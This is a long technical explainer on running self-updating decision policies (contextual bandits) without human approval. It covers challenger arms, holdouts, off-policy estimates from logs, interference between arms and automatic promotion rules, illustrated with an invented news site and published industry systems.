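# Deploying self-updating decision policies without human review: challengers, slow-decline monitoring and automatic alerts

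## What a self-updating policy is and what the missing reviewer used to do

A self-updating decision policy is a software rule that chooses an action for each incoming case and is then replaced by a newer version, trained on the results, without a person approving the change. Typical uses are picking headlines, placing advertisements, setting prices and deciding which notification to send to whom. The cycle can be short. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, takes one and a half to two hours to release a model and collect the data for the next one, according to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026).

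Ordinarily, an experiment compares a new decision rule with the old one, and a person reviews the result and approves the new rule before it is used on the public. Neither step fits easily into two hours. It is easier to see what could replace them after looking at how such a system works and what goes wrong with its data.

### A news site with a million decisions a day

From here on, the calculations use an invented news site that makes one million decisions a day. At each visit, the site picks one of four topics (politics, sport, technology or arts) and shows the top headline from that topic. Visitors click within 20 seconds 5% of the time, which makes 50,000 clicks a day. A similar site, with click rates of 2 to 5%, is an example in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a textbook on learning from one's own choices.

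The context is the information the site has about a visit before it chooses a topic, such as location, time of day and perhaps age. The action is the topic it shows. The reward is the number it tries to raise, here 1 for a click and 0 for none. A policy is a rule that maps contexts to actions, possibly with some randomness. The randomness allows exploration, which means showing topics that the current rule does not favour. Without exploration, the site would never find out that the rule was wrong about those topics.

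The simplest way to explore is to follow the current rule most of the time and pick a topic at random in a fixed share of visits, say 10%. The favoured topic then has a probability of 92.5%, and each of the other three has 2.5%. At each visit, the site must record the propensity, which is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. If the unfavoured topics earn clicks 4% of the time instead of 5%, exploration loses the site about 750 clicks a day over the 75,000 visits that receive those topics.

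### Explore, log, learn, deploy

The system runs in a loop of four steps. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that used this loop to give the MSN home page a new model every five minutes.

1. **Explore.** A visitor arrives, the policy assigns a probability to each topic, and the web server draws one.
2. **Log.** The server stores the context, the action and the propensity under a unique identifier. The click comes in later, usually by a separate route, and a second program uses the identifier to join it to the decision.
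3. **Learn.** A training program searches the joined records for a policy with a higher average reward.
4. **Deploy.** The new policy replaces the old one as the rule that the site follows when it is not exploring.

Slivkins wants the fourth step to be automatic and frequent. As a safeguard, he suggests human oversight, a computed comparison of the new policy with others, or both. A self-updating policy has no human oversight, so it must rely on the comparison alone.

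In practice, a self-updating policy usually controls a small part of a larger system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes production systems in which the learner adjusts one component and leaves the rest unchanged. At Meta, for instance, the learner tunes the parameters of an existing controller for advertising bids. This limits the damage a bad update can do, though a bid parameter or a headline slot can still affect a lot of money.

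### Why the data are partial, late and shaped by the policy

In ordinary machine learning, the label on a photograph of a dog is enough to grade any prediction about that photograph, but a click shows only how a visitor responded to what the site chose to show. If the site showed sport and the visitor left, nobody knows what the same visitor would have done with politics. Agarwal and colleagues call this partial feedback (textbooks also say bandit feedback). A larger log does not solve the problem. A site that never shows arts stories to young readers could collect a billion records and still have no data on how those readers respond to arts stories.

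Results also arrive late, and the time between a decision and the result used to judge it is called the outcome delay. The delay for a click is seconds, but few businesses care about clicks for their own sake. The main reward for the recommender in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) is a user's engagement over 60 days. With such a reward and one update a day, the news site would make 60 million decisions and go through 60 policy versions before the first complete result arrived.

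A common way around the delay is to train on a substitute outcome that can be measured sooner. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, describe notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where the outcome that matters, a conversion such as a purchase or a booking, becomes visible only weeks after the message. They train on a proxy reward observable soon after sending. Even the proxy provides no feedback until the first window over which it accumulates has ended, and no verdict can be trusted until the real outcome is known.

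Uneven delays in feedback subtly bias what a policy learns. Clicks on sensational headlines come fast, so a learner that trains on whatever has arrived so far will overrate those headlines for a while. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues hold every record for the same fixed time before training on it, and count the reward as zero if no click has arrived by then.

Drift is a real change over time in how outcomes depend on contexts and actions. During the Olympics, for example, the same visitor at the same hour becomes more likely to click on sport. Slivkins observes that applications have only periods of near-stability, and he offers a rule of thumb for whether a learner can keep up. The number of rare events, here clicks, within one stable period should far exceed the number of actions multiplied by the number of features in the context. If readers' tastes hold still for a week, the news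 site collects 350,000 clicks, far more than the 12 it gets by multiplying 4 topics by 3 features. If it chooses among 100 individual articles with 1,000 features instead, the product rises to 100,000. If the stable period also shrinks to a day, the site collects only 50,000 clicks, which is no longer enough.

The policy itself causes some of the change. Behdin and colleagues list this alongside three other sources: shifts in the surroundings, new goals set by the owners, and situations that never came up in training. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what people want, and their new reactions become the next training set. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) warns that small distortions compound in this way.

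The compounding can be hard to see from any one user's records. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated shoppers buying from an online store whose recommender was periodically retrained on their purchases. Each shopper's purchases grew more varied, while the store's total demand concentrated on fewer items under most of the recommenders tested. The simulation can't establish how large the effect is in a real store, but it shows that a per-person measure can improve while the collective one worsens.

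Data corruption is a fault in the recorded data that looks like drift, a real change in the world, and the policy should not learn from it. At MSN, editors sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the policy's choice. Agarwal and colleagues note that typical systems record only the editors' pick, so the logged propensity belongs to a different action. Suppose the news site's click rate falls from 5% to 4% one day. Readers may be tired of an election, or the program that reports clicks may be losing a fifth of them. An engineer would want to know which before doing anything, but an unattended loop trains on the records either way and deploys a new policy by the next day.

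### Neighbouring arrangements

Many learning systems in production do not update themselves in this sense. Developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has slipped, a pattern that Behdin and colleagues call train-then-fix. A frozen policy is comparatively easy to monitor because if results get worse, either the world or the data has changed. With a self-updating policy, the last update could also be the cause, and with daily updates there may be several updates to check.

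A second arrangement automates training but has a person supervise the release. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintain models in service. Retraining schedules ranged from hourly to every few months, and no one reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. The engineers personally reviewed the metrics and supervised each step of the release from a small group of customers to a larger one, although the interviewers had expected evaluation and release to be automatic too.

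Those interviews date from 2021 and 2022, and much more of the work before release has since been automated. *AgentX* (2026) reports that software agents at the Chinese video company Kuaishou turned 374 ideas for changing the recommender into 10 launchable rollouts in three weeks, writing the code and running the experiments themselves. The releases still had to pass live experiments, guardrails (metrics that a change may not worsen) and human review.

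The live experiments are A/B tests, which split users at random between two variants, keep each user in the same group throughout, and compare the groups on a measure chosen beforehand. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) reports a typical recent test, in which 5% of traffic went to a new model and 5% to the old one, with about 11 million requests a day in each group. After a month, the team swapped the groups for two more weeks to rule out effects of season and novelty.

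A six-week test is reasonable for one model, but a policy that updates daily would produce about 45 versions in that time, so the test could never judge a particular version before the next replaced it. A team can still compare the whole self-updating system in one arm with a fixed policy in the other. That experiment measures whether updating helps on average, but it doesn't evaluate the latest version on its own.

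Without a human reviewer, the system itself has to compare each new version with the current one. The champion is the version that currently serves most or all of the traffic. A challenger is a candidate version that the system compares with the champion before the candidate may replace it.

### Three meanings of "no human in the loop"

"Without human review" can mean that nobody approves updates, that nobody monitors the policy, or that nobody can intervene. These conditions are separate, and only the first is part of the definition of a self-updating policy.

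*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a gate, a person whose contribution is necessary for any output at all, and a switch, a person who can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs on its own. Which role a person has depends on the process being considered, and the news site has two, choosing headlines and updating the policy that chooses them. If a reviewer needed five seconds per headline, approving a million decisions a day would take about 174 people working eight-hour shifts, which nobody proposes. A single engineer could easily review one new policy a day, so removing the gate at that pace is a choice about cost and speed. At one update every five minutes, or 288 a day, careful review of each policy is hardly possible.

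Someone can watch a system without acting as a gate, by following a dashboard as it runs or by reading the logs once a week and adjusting what happens next. Baum and Laux argue that a person who watches and never steps in is still doing something, because they would have corrected a faulty output. An engineer can also act as a gate without overseeing anything, by clicking "approve" on every nightly model unread.

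The third condition, that nobody can intervene, is the most serious, and it can hold even when many people are watching. The example given is emergency braking in an autonomous car, which is over before a driver could react. The choice of a single headline is also too quick for anyone to intervene, but a policy version that stays in service for a day can be replaced if somebody has kept the earlier version and has the authority to restore it.

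People can also control a system in advance by setting limits on what it may do, for example with a written test that decides which updates go into service. Baum and Laux count this as control only if somebody can observe how the system behaves and revise the limits. Otherwise, the limits are ordinary design.

None of this makes human involvement good in itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reviewers start to rubber-stamp approvals as the volume rises, and that monitoring depends on people staying vigilant, which they do less over time. The fair standard for an unattended system is therefore what reviewers actually achieved.

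### Four jobs to fill

Together, the experiment and the reviewer provided a fair comparison, a decision about when to stop, a way to notice when something looked wrong, and someone accountable for the result.

The comparison came from random assignment. If the news site installs a new policy on Saturday and clicks rise from 5.0% to 5.3%, the policy may be better or Saturday readers may have more time. Randomly assigning that Saturday's readers to the old or new policy separates the two explanations. This precaution matters because most changes don't improve what they were meant to improve. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft did. Those were people's ideas for new features, and a model retrained on fresh data may well do better, but the figure gives little reason to assume that a newer policy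 is an improvement.

The reviewer also had to decide when there was enough evidence, which people are not naturally good at. Kohavi and colleagues describe teams who watched a new experiment closely, saw the effect climb over the first four days, and concluded that users were warming to the feature. Such a trend is often what one should expect as noisy data accumulates. A program that checks every hour has far more chances of a false positive than a team that looks once a day, unless its stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks.

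The third job is the hardest to write down. A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and found the advertisements relatively more useful. An automatic rule based only on those two numbers would have promoted the buggy version. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a training program in which two variables had been swapped but accuracy stayed high. A colleague found the error only because they were "just curiously reading the code". Another engineer noticed that data meant to cover 50 American states covered only 40. People are not always this attentive. In the same interviews, an engineer who worked on recommender systems admitted to ignoring most alerts and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action.

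Finally, a named person was responsible for each model. At several of the companies in the interviews, one engineer was on call for each model for a week or two at a time. That engineer opened a ticket for every fault and wrote up the major ones at the end of the shift. Someone still has to be responsible once the approval step is removed, but it is less clear who. When an update that nobody approved does harm, the person who wrote the promotion test and the person who receives the alerts can each plausibly blame the other, so the organisation has to decide beforehand which of them is responsible.

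## Small comparison arms: challengers, holdouts and estimates from logs

Random assignment used to show whether a new policy had caused a change in clicks. An unattended system still has to estimate what would have happened under the other policy, and it can do so in four ways.

In a live challenger arm, the challenger serves a small random share of visits, say 1%, while the champion serves the rest, and the site compares their click rates over the same days. In a shadow run, the challenger scores every live visit, but the site acts only on the champion's choices. A holdout keeps a small share of visits on a fixed reference policy for months, so the site can compare the current champion with it. An off-policy estimate uses the champion's past decisions to estimate how the challenger would have performed, which requires no extra traffic.

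A challenger arm compares one version with its predecessor, while a holdout tests the whole run of updates and is better at catching slow losses. Shadow runs and off-policy estimates avoid showing the challenger to visitors, but they depend on assumptions that a live arm doesn't need.

### From credit cards to headlines

Lenders were using challengers long before websites existed. Thomas, Ho and Scherer, in *Time will tell*, trace behavioural scoring to a system that Fair Isaac introduced for the retailer Montgomery Ward in the late 1960s. Behavioural scoring rates existing borrowers by how they have recently paid and spent. Lenders can't decide from a score alone what to do about a late payer, so they keep the existing collection policy for most customers and try a new one, the challenger, on a much smaller random group until it is clear which works better.

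Fair Isaac later sold software for this, called TRIAD. According to American Banker's *Cards briefs*, lenders in Europe and the United States had used it since 1985, and 120 companies applied it to 275 million accounts a month. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank regulator's manual for examiners, notes that smaller banks may lack the capital or infrastructure for such a system. Fair Isaac, now called FICO, recommends in *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* that challengers get less than 10% of traffic. It contrasts this with A/B testing, which usually splits traffic evenly, but the two differ statistically only in the sizes of their groups.

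The bigger difference is that a self-updating policy can change more at once and leaves less time for review. FICO's typical challenger differs from the champion by one deliberate change, such as a stricter rule for accepting risk. Lenders usually wait 12 months before labelling a borrower good or bad, so a person has plenty of time to review the results. The news site's challenger is a retrained model that may differ from the champion in every weight, and another follows the next day.

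### When a shadow run is enough

A shadow run is a valid test of a challenger only if the challenger's output would not have changed the outcome. Suppose the news site also forecasts how many visits it will get the next day. A new forecasting model can run in shadow for a month, and each evening the site can compare the new model's forecast with the actual count, which would have been the same whichever model was live.

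This doesn't work for headlines, because the log holds no response to a topic that only the challenger would have shown. Scoring the challenger on visits where both policies make the same choice doesn't help, because those visits give no evidence about which policy is better. A forecast can also become an action, as when a company starts sending discounts to the subscribers its model predicts will cancel.

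A shadow run of a headline policy is still useful for finding crashes, missing inputs and slow responses, and for counting how often the challenger disagrees with the champion. Agarwal and colleagues report that when MSN adopted its learning service, the processor load per request on its front-end servers rose by 4.9%. MSN accepted the increase, but the operators of a site with less spare capacity would want to know about it before it affected any visitors.

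Occasionally the old policy's logs show what the alternatives would have done. The same paper describes a Microsoft cloud team that had to decide how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before moving its work elsewhere. The existing policy waited ten minutes, so the team could simulate any shorter wait. If a machine came back after four minutes, for example, the log showed what would have happened under a three-minute or six-minute limit. The team estimated a 19% reduction in wasted time. It loses this information once a shorter limit goes live, because if the system gives up on a machine after three minutes, nobody learns whether it would have recovered after four.

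### How large the arm has to be

Suppose a challenger would lower the click rate from the champion's 5.0% to 4.9%, a relative drop of 2%. Tests are usually designed to wrongly report a difference in either direction only 5% of the time if the policies are equally good (a two-sided 5% level), and to detect a real drop of the chosen size 80% of the time (80% power). To meet both requirements, the drop has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% power.

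The variance of a single click at a 5% rate is 0.05 × 0.95, and the drop is 0.001, so the number of decisions the challenger must make is

2.8² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 372,000.

Chance variation in the champion's 99% of the traffic adds another 1%, bringing the total to about 376,000 decisions. A 1% arm receives 10,000 decisions a day, so it needs about 38 days. The table repeats the calculation for larger arms. The last two columns give the clicks at stake during the test for the 2% difference.

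| Challenger's share | Days to detect a 2% drop | Days to detect a 0.5% drop | Clicks lost if the challenger is 2% worse | Clicks missed if it is 2% better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 602 | 380 | 37,000 |
| 5% | 8 | 125 | 390 | 7,400 |
| 10% | 4 | 66 | 410 | 3,700 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 24 | 740 | 740 |

Detecting a drop a quarter as large takes 16 times as long, because the required number of decisions is inversely proportional to the square of the drop's size. If the challenger is slightly worse, a smaller arm saves hardly any clicks, because the 1% arm loses fewer clicks each day than the 5% arm but has to run almost five times as long. If the challenger is better, the 1% arm leaves 99% of visitors without the improvement for more than a month.

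A small arm does protect against disasters. If a bug halves the click rate, a 1% arm loses 250 clicks a day, whereas a full release would lose 25,000. A drop this large also shows up after about 600 decisions, which the arm collects in an hour and a half.

None of these arms can detect a 2% loss in a daily version before the next one arrives. In one day, a 1% arm can detect a drop of about 12%, a 5% arm a drop of 5.6%, and even an equal split a drop of 2.4%. The news site is large, and smaller sites need longer. Complex, a media site that Agarwal and colleagues worked with, had about 35,000 events a day. At the news site's click rate, a 5% arm on Complex would need more than seven months to detect a 2% drop.

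These figures also treat every decision as independent. If the site keeps each reader in one group, as it usually should, ten visits by one reader carry less information than single visits by ten readers, so the test takes longer.

### Estimating a challenger from the champion's log

The site can sometimes evaluate the challenger faster from the log, provided the champion explored and the site recorded its propensities. Suppose the challenger would show sport on a certain kind of visit, and the champion shows sport there with a probability of 0.025. Out of 1,000 such visits, only about 25 will record a response to sport. The site can count each click among those 25 as 40 clicks (1 ÷ 0.025) to estimate how many clicks sport would have received across all 1,000. In general, a decision that matches the challenger's choice occurs with probability *p* and contributes its reward *r* divided by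 *p*, so its average contribution is *p* × (*r* ÷ *p*) = *r*, the reward the challenger would have earned.

Averaging over all *N* logged decisions gives the inverse propensity estimate:

estimate = (1/*N*) × the sum of (reward ÷ propensity) over the decisions where the challenger would have done the same.

Here are six visits from an invented log.

| Visit | Topic shown | Propensity | Click | Challenger's topic | Contribution |
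|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | politics | 0.925 | 1 | politics | 1.08 |
| 2 | politics | 0.925 | 0 | sport | 0 (no match) |
| 3 | sport | 0.025 | 1 | sport | 40 |
| 4 | technology | 0.925 | 0 | technology | 0 |
| 5 | arts | 0.025 | 0 | politics | 0 (no match) |
| 6 | sport | 0.925 | 1 | arts | 0 (no match) |

The contributions add up to 41.08, and dividing by six gives 6.8 clicks per visit, which is impossible because a visit can produce at most one click. The formula is right on average over many logs, but in this one most of the total comes from a single lucky click at a low propensity. The variance of one visit's contribution is roughly the click rate divided by the propensity. That is 0.05 where the challenger picks the champion's favourite topic and 2 where it picks another, nearly 40 times as much.

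A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights (1 ÷ propensity for each match) instead of by *N*. This self-normalised estimate is slightly biased but much steadier, and it can't exceed one click per visit. In the table it is 41.08 ÷ 42.16, or 0.97, which is a possible click rate but still depends almost entirely on visit 3.

Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, recommend monitoring the effective sample size, which is roughly how many fully informative observations the weighted log is worth. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the six visits above, it is 1.1. In their example, the logging policy explores 10% of the time among 20 actions and the challenger agrees with its favourite action in half the cases, so the effective sample size is only about 1% of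 the log.

The news site does better because it has only four topics. Suppose the challenger disagrees with the champion's favourite on a tenth of visits. A day's log of a million decisions then has an effective sample size of about 200,000, and the site can detect an overall drop of about 2.5% with the same 80% power. That nearly matches a day-long equal split, without showing the challenger to any visitors. If the challenger disagrees everywhere, the smallest detectable drop rises to about 8%. A log is therefore most informative about small policy changes, but these also tend to have small effects. A challenger that differs on a tenth of visits would have to lose a quarter of the clicks on those visits to lower the overall rate by 2.5%.

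A log is useful mainly because the site can reuse it for every new challenger, while a live test needs separate visitors for each policy. Agarwal and colleagues show that the error of estimates from a log grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. In their example, the data for 21 A/B tests would be enough to evaluate a billion policies. But the error also depends on the smallest propensity in the log, and it grows without bound as that propensity approaches zero.

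*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that the estimate can be highly biased when the logging policy never takes some of the actions. Suppose the challenger would show arts stories to young readers, who make up a fifth of visits, and the champion has never done so. Those visits add nothing to the estimate, so a challenger with a true click rate of 5% everywhere gets an estimate of 4%. One remedy is to restrict the challenger to actions the champion sometimes takes. That makes the estimate valid but prevents the challenger from discovering better actions outside that set. The alternative is a champion that sometimes takes every action, which the paper describes as unrealistic for systems with many poor actions.

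In the simplest case, every action has the same propensity. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) uses such logs for replay, which keeps the records where the tested algorithm picks the article that was shown and discards the rest. Because the algorithm can learn from the kept records, replay can test a self-updating system as well as a frozen version. The guarantee assumes that visits are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, so drift undermines it. Collecting random logs also reduces clicks. If the news site showed random topics to everyone, it would lose about 7,500 clicks a day. Limiting this to 1% of visits cuts the loss to 75 clicks but leaves only 2,500 usable records a day.

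### What support chatbots found when they checked

*Lessons on off-policy methods from a notification component of a chatbot* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares log estimates with live results at the cable company Comcast. When a customer opened the support app, the policy could show a card offering help with the internet connection, one offering help with television, or no card. The project began with only 30,000 records a month. At that volume and the news site's click rate, even an equal split would need about four years to detect a 2% drop, so estimates from logs were an obvious option.

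The quality of the estimates depended on which policy had produced the log. Logs from a deterministic policy, which always makes the same choice in the same situation, led to severely biased estimates. Adding some random choices to the production policy didn't solve the problem, and estimates from its log greatly overstated a new model's live click rate. Estimates from a fully random policy's log understated it by about 10%. The best log came from a purpose-built policy that sorted customers by their likely problem and gave the more plausible cards higher probabilities. With enough data, estimates from that log came within 5% of the live result.

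In theory the random log should have been accurate. Rome and colleagues suspect that the app's business rules sometimes overrode the random choice, which made the recorded propensity of one in three wrong, and that the log went too far back. They advise testing a log on a policy whose performance is already known, by estimating the current champion's click rate and comparing it with the observed rate. An unattended system could run that check before every update. Still, an error of 5% is larger than the 2% difference that matters to the news site. Some of the error may cancel when the site compares two policies on the same log, but relying on this for a final decision would be unwise.

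A different fault made the offline results wrong for Microsoft's support chatbot. Karampatziakis and colleagues wanted a customer who repeated a question to get the same answer, so the program generated its random choices from the customer's identifier and the question. When the identifier began arriving empty for a large fraction of the data, those customers all got the same choice if they asked the same question, but the log still recorded propensities as if the choices had been independent.

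The team found two ways to get more information from a log. One is to explore among plausible alternatives instead of treating all unfavoured actions alike. The other is to penalise a new policy during training for moving away from the policy that produced the log. The penalty increased the effective sample size up to fivefold with little effect on the average reward. It also suits unattended updating, because a policy that changes only a little at a time is less likely to do something unexpected overnight.

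Their system could deploy a new policy automatically when it met preset conditions, or leave the choice to an operator. *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) describes a more cautious arrangement. A new policy could enter a live experiment only if its estimated reward was higher than the logging policy's and the estimate had low variance, because noisy estimates often did not match live results. Where traffic allows it, this seems the right approach, since logs can screen many challengers without using live traffic and a live arm can then test those that pass.

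### The Decision Service

The Decision Service, the Microsoft system behind MSN's five-minute updates, routinely estimated policies' performance from logs. Its training program applied the inverse propensity formula to each new record and displayed running estimates for any policies the operator had specified. These could include "safe" baselines, which the operator could evaluate without deploying them.

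Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this by replaying a day of MSN data. They compared the learning policy with three fixed rules, which always showed the first, second or third article in the editors' ranking. The learning policy overtook the editors' first choice after 65,000 interactions, about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests a second, and finished the day 42% ahead. The estimates appeared within about 10 seconds of each interaction. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using these estimates to roll back a policy that strays too far from what its predecessor would have achieved, or to raise an alert when it falls behind a baseline. The demonstration shows that the measurement works, but it did not test an automatic response, and several customers were still only planning alerts at the time.

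The service improved results in live deployments. In a two-week A/B test on MSN's home page, it increased clicks over the editors' ordering by more than 25% in one part of the page and by 5.3% in another with ten times the traffic. Measures of longer-term engagement, such as sessions per user, held steady or improved. At Complex, the gain over the editors was more than 30%. TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for advertisements, earned 18% more than with an earlier learner that ignored context.

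These results come from the system's own builders and concern the system as a whole, so they don't show that each update was safe. MSN also needed a lot of exploration to get its good data. By default, it chose at random on 33% of decisions, more than three times the news site's share.

The most useful part of the paper for anyone planning to remove the reviewer is a set of tests with deliberately introduced errors. The team trained policies on 80% of a day's MSN data, both clean and corrupted, and compared the performance predicted in training with the performance on the remaining 20%. With clean data, the two always agreed within 5%. They differed by a factor of 3 when editorial overrides replaced 10% of the logged actions but left the old propensities in place, 8.7 when the inputs included the chosen action, 2.4 when users' demographic data was lost after training, and 1.3 when clicks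 on popular articles arrived early.

An error of that size would be larger than any real difference between champion and challenger, and an automatic test based on the log would promote the challenger if the error favoured it. A live arm needs only a count of visits and clicks in each group, so a wrong propensity can't distort the comparison, though a fault in counting clicks still could.

Microsoft later offered this kind of learning loop as a commercial product, Azure AI Personalizer. According to Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Personalizer*, the company stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and set the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. Customers that had handed their decisions to the service also needed a fallback for its withdrawal.

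### When the arms affect each other

The calculations so far hold only if the two arms are separate, but in a self-updating system they often share training data. Suppose the challenger explores more than the champion and both retrain every night on the combined log. The champion then learns from the challenger's discoveries without losing reward to the extra exploration, so the measured difference shrinks or even reverses. Corrupted records from one arm can also damage both policies, and the comparison then shows no difference even though the whole site is getting worse.

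Giving each arm its own training data removes the leak, but leaves the smaller arm with far less data to learn from. A 1% arm at the news site collects about 500 clicks a day, while the champion collects 49,500. If the challenger does worse, the reason may be a poor learning method or too little data. A fairer design gives each learning method a small arm of the same size, trains each method only on its own arm's records, and leaves the rest of the traffic out of the comparison. To compare two finished versions instead, the site can freeze both for the length of the test, which also removes the leak.

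The timing of the test matters even with separate data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a notification policy built on Horizon, Facebook's system for training decision policies. The first version learned only from the old system's logs. It then served a fraction of users and retrained daily on the resulting data. In the A/B test, the policy initially performed about as well as the old system, then improved as its own data replaced the old logs. Stopping the test in the first few days would have meant rejecting a policy that later outperformed the old system.

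Users in one arm can also affect results in another. Off-policy estimates and ordinary A/B tests both assume that the reward for a decision depends only on the action taken in that context, a condition that *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calls consistency. Suppose plumbers on an online marketplace have 100 free appointments a day, and customers always fill them. The site splits customers equally, and the challenger sends its half an earlier reminder. That half now books 60 appointments, leaving 40 for the other half. Even with more data and a perfect log, the test would show a 50% advantage for the challenger, but sending everyone the early reminder would still fill only 100 appointments.

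The usual solution is to randomise larger units, such as whole cities, or to switch an entire market between the policies on alternate days. People in different cities rarely compete for the same plumber. But 40 cities provide only 40 units to compare, however many customers live in them, so the test becomes much less sensitive. This problem is smaller for headlines than for appointments, because one reader's click doesn't stop another from reading the story. Readers do share links, though, and clicks in one arm affect the "most read" list shown to the other.

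### When the reference grows stale

A holdout avoids some of these problems if its reference policy never retrains, but that policy becomes outdated as conditions change. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it unchanged on the next two days. On the second day, it achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained that day, and on the third day only 46%.

A holdout that ages this quickly soon becomes too easy to beat. Suppose a fresh policy at the news site could get a 5% click rate, the frozen holdout has fallen to 2.3%, and a fault has reduced the champion to 4.5%. The champion still looks almost twice as good as the holdout, although it has lost a tenth of its clicks. At 1% of traffic, the holdout also loses about 270 clicks a day compared with a fresh policy.

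For news, a better reference is a fixed rule whose content stays current, such as showing whatever the editors have ranked first. The rule doesn't learn, so a faulty update can't corrupt it. But the editors' choices may get better or worse, so a change in the gap between the champion and the reference can come from either one. Where tastes and stock change slowly, a frozen policy may remain a fair reference for much longer. The site can check whether it is still fair by occasionally training a new policy on recent data and measuring how far the frozen one has fallen behind.

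## The promotion rule: when one update may replace the serving policy

A promotion rule is the automatic test that decides whether a challenger becomes champion, based on an estimate of the challenger's performance from a live arm or a log. Because the estimate is noisy, every rule will sometimes promote a worse policy and sometimes reject a better one. Making one of these mistakes rarer makes the other more common.

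If the news site splits a day's visits equally between champion and challenger, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.9% of the click rate. The table shows how often each of three possible rules would promote the challenger.

| Challenger's true click rate | Rule: measures higher | Rule: measures significantly higher | Rule: measures no more than 1% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% worse | 1% | under 0.1% | 13% |
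| 1% worse | 13% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | 2.5% | 87% |
| 1% better | 87% | 21% | 99% |
| 2% better | 99% | 63% | over 99.9% |

"Significantly higher" means higher by at least 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% test. The rule in the last column has a tolerance margin of 1%, so a challenger can measure up to 1% worse than the champion and still be accepted.

The significance rule rejects four out of five challengers that are 1% better. That is acceptable if most challengers are no improvement, or if each change of policy has drawbacks of its own. A tolerance margin makes sense when the owner wants the new version for another reason, such as lower running costs, but small losses that pass the test can add up over many promotions.

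A strict rule does less harm than one might expect when conditions change quickly, because a stale champion soon falls far enough behind for the gap to be detected quickly. At MSN, a day-old policy got 73% as many clicks as a fresh one. With traffic split evenly between two policies, the news site would detect a gap of that size in about ten minutes.

### Better on which data?

The result also depends on the data used for the comparison. The most common choice is held-out data, which are records from the same period as the training data but not used in training. A model that has merely memorised its training records does badly on held-out records, so this test catches overfitting and many programming errors. But if the logging system recorded the wrong actions, the held-out records contain the same fault. They also come from the past, so they can't show how the challenger will do next week.

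The new policy and the serving policy need to be scored on the same records. McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, divided two public datasets into eight consecutive chunks, trained a new model after each chunk, and compared six ways of choosing which model to use next. One of these, the held-out rule, compared the new model's score with the old model's earlier score on different data. On census data, where the task was to predict who earned over $50,000, this rule achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two income groups) of 0.600, compared with 0.592 for always deploying the newest model. Testing the new model against the current one on incoming data did much better, at 0.657.

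Testing on incoming data is more realistic because it shows how the challenger performs after its training ends. The drawback is that the challenger is already a week old after a one-week trial. A shadow run isn't enough for headlines, so the site also needs a live arm or an off-policy estimate.

A frozen set is a fixed collection of cases with known right answers that the training program never has access to. It can reveal that a challenger has lost a particular ability even though its average has improved, but only on the kinds of cases the set contains.

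Each test misses something, but every test added to the promotion rule also rejects some good challengers. If a challenger is exactly as good as the champion and must measure at least as well on five independent measures, it will pass all five only about 3% of the time, or (½)⁵. A more practical rule requires an improvement on one main measure and allows the others to be worse by a small margin.

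### SmartChoices: rules written by the users

*SmartChoices* (Golovin, Donahue and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google service that automated most of this process. An engineer who wanted to replace a hand-written rule, such as one for choosing which file to drop from a cache, specified the context, the possible actions and the feedback. The service then trained new policies as data arrived and evaluated each one on held-out data, including off-policy comparisons with other policies. The engineer set the requirements a policy had to meet, separately for different parts of the traffic if necessary.

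Many teams deployed each policy as soon as it passed its checks, while others sent it to a test environment first. The application looked up its current policy by a version tag, which is a name such as "live". To promote a challenger, the service only had to point the tag at it, and in an emergency an engineer could point the tag back with a single command.

Every application also had to name a default action, which it took before the first policy was ready and whenever the model produced an error, such as an infinite predicted reward. The service could estimate from the log how a policy that always took the default action would perform, which gave the promotion rule a fixed reference.

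The service alerted engineers to missing data, numerical errors in training, and long periods in which no new policy had passed. Designers can easily forget the last alert, but without it, a rule that rejects every challenger could leave an ageing policy in service for months.

People still reviewed the promotion rule. Its requirements were in a configuration file, and teams could require a code review for every change to it. Approving the rule once takes far less time than approving each policy, but it makes a mistake in the rule more serious.

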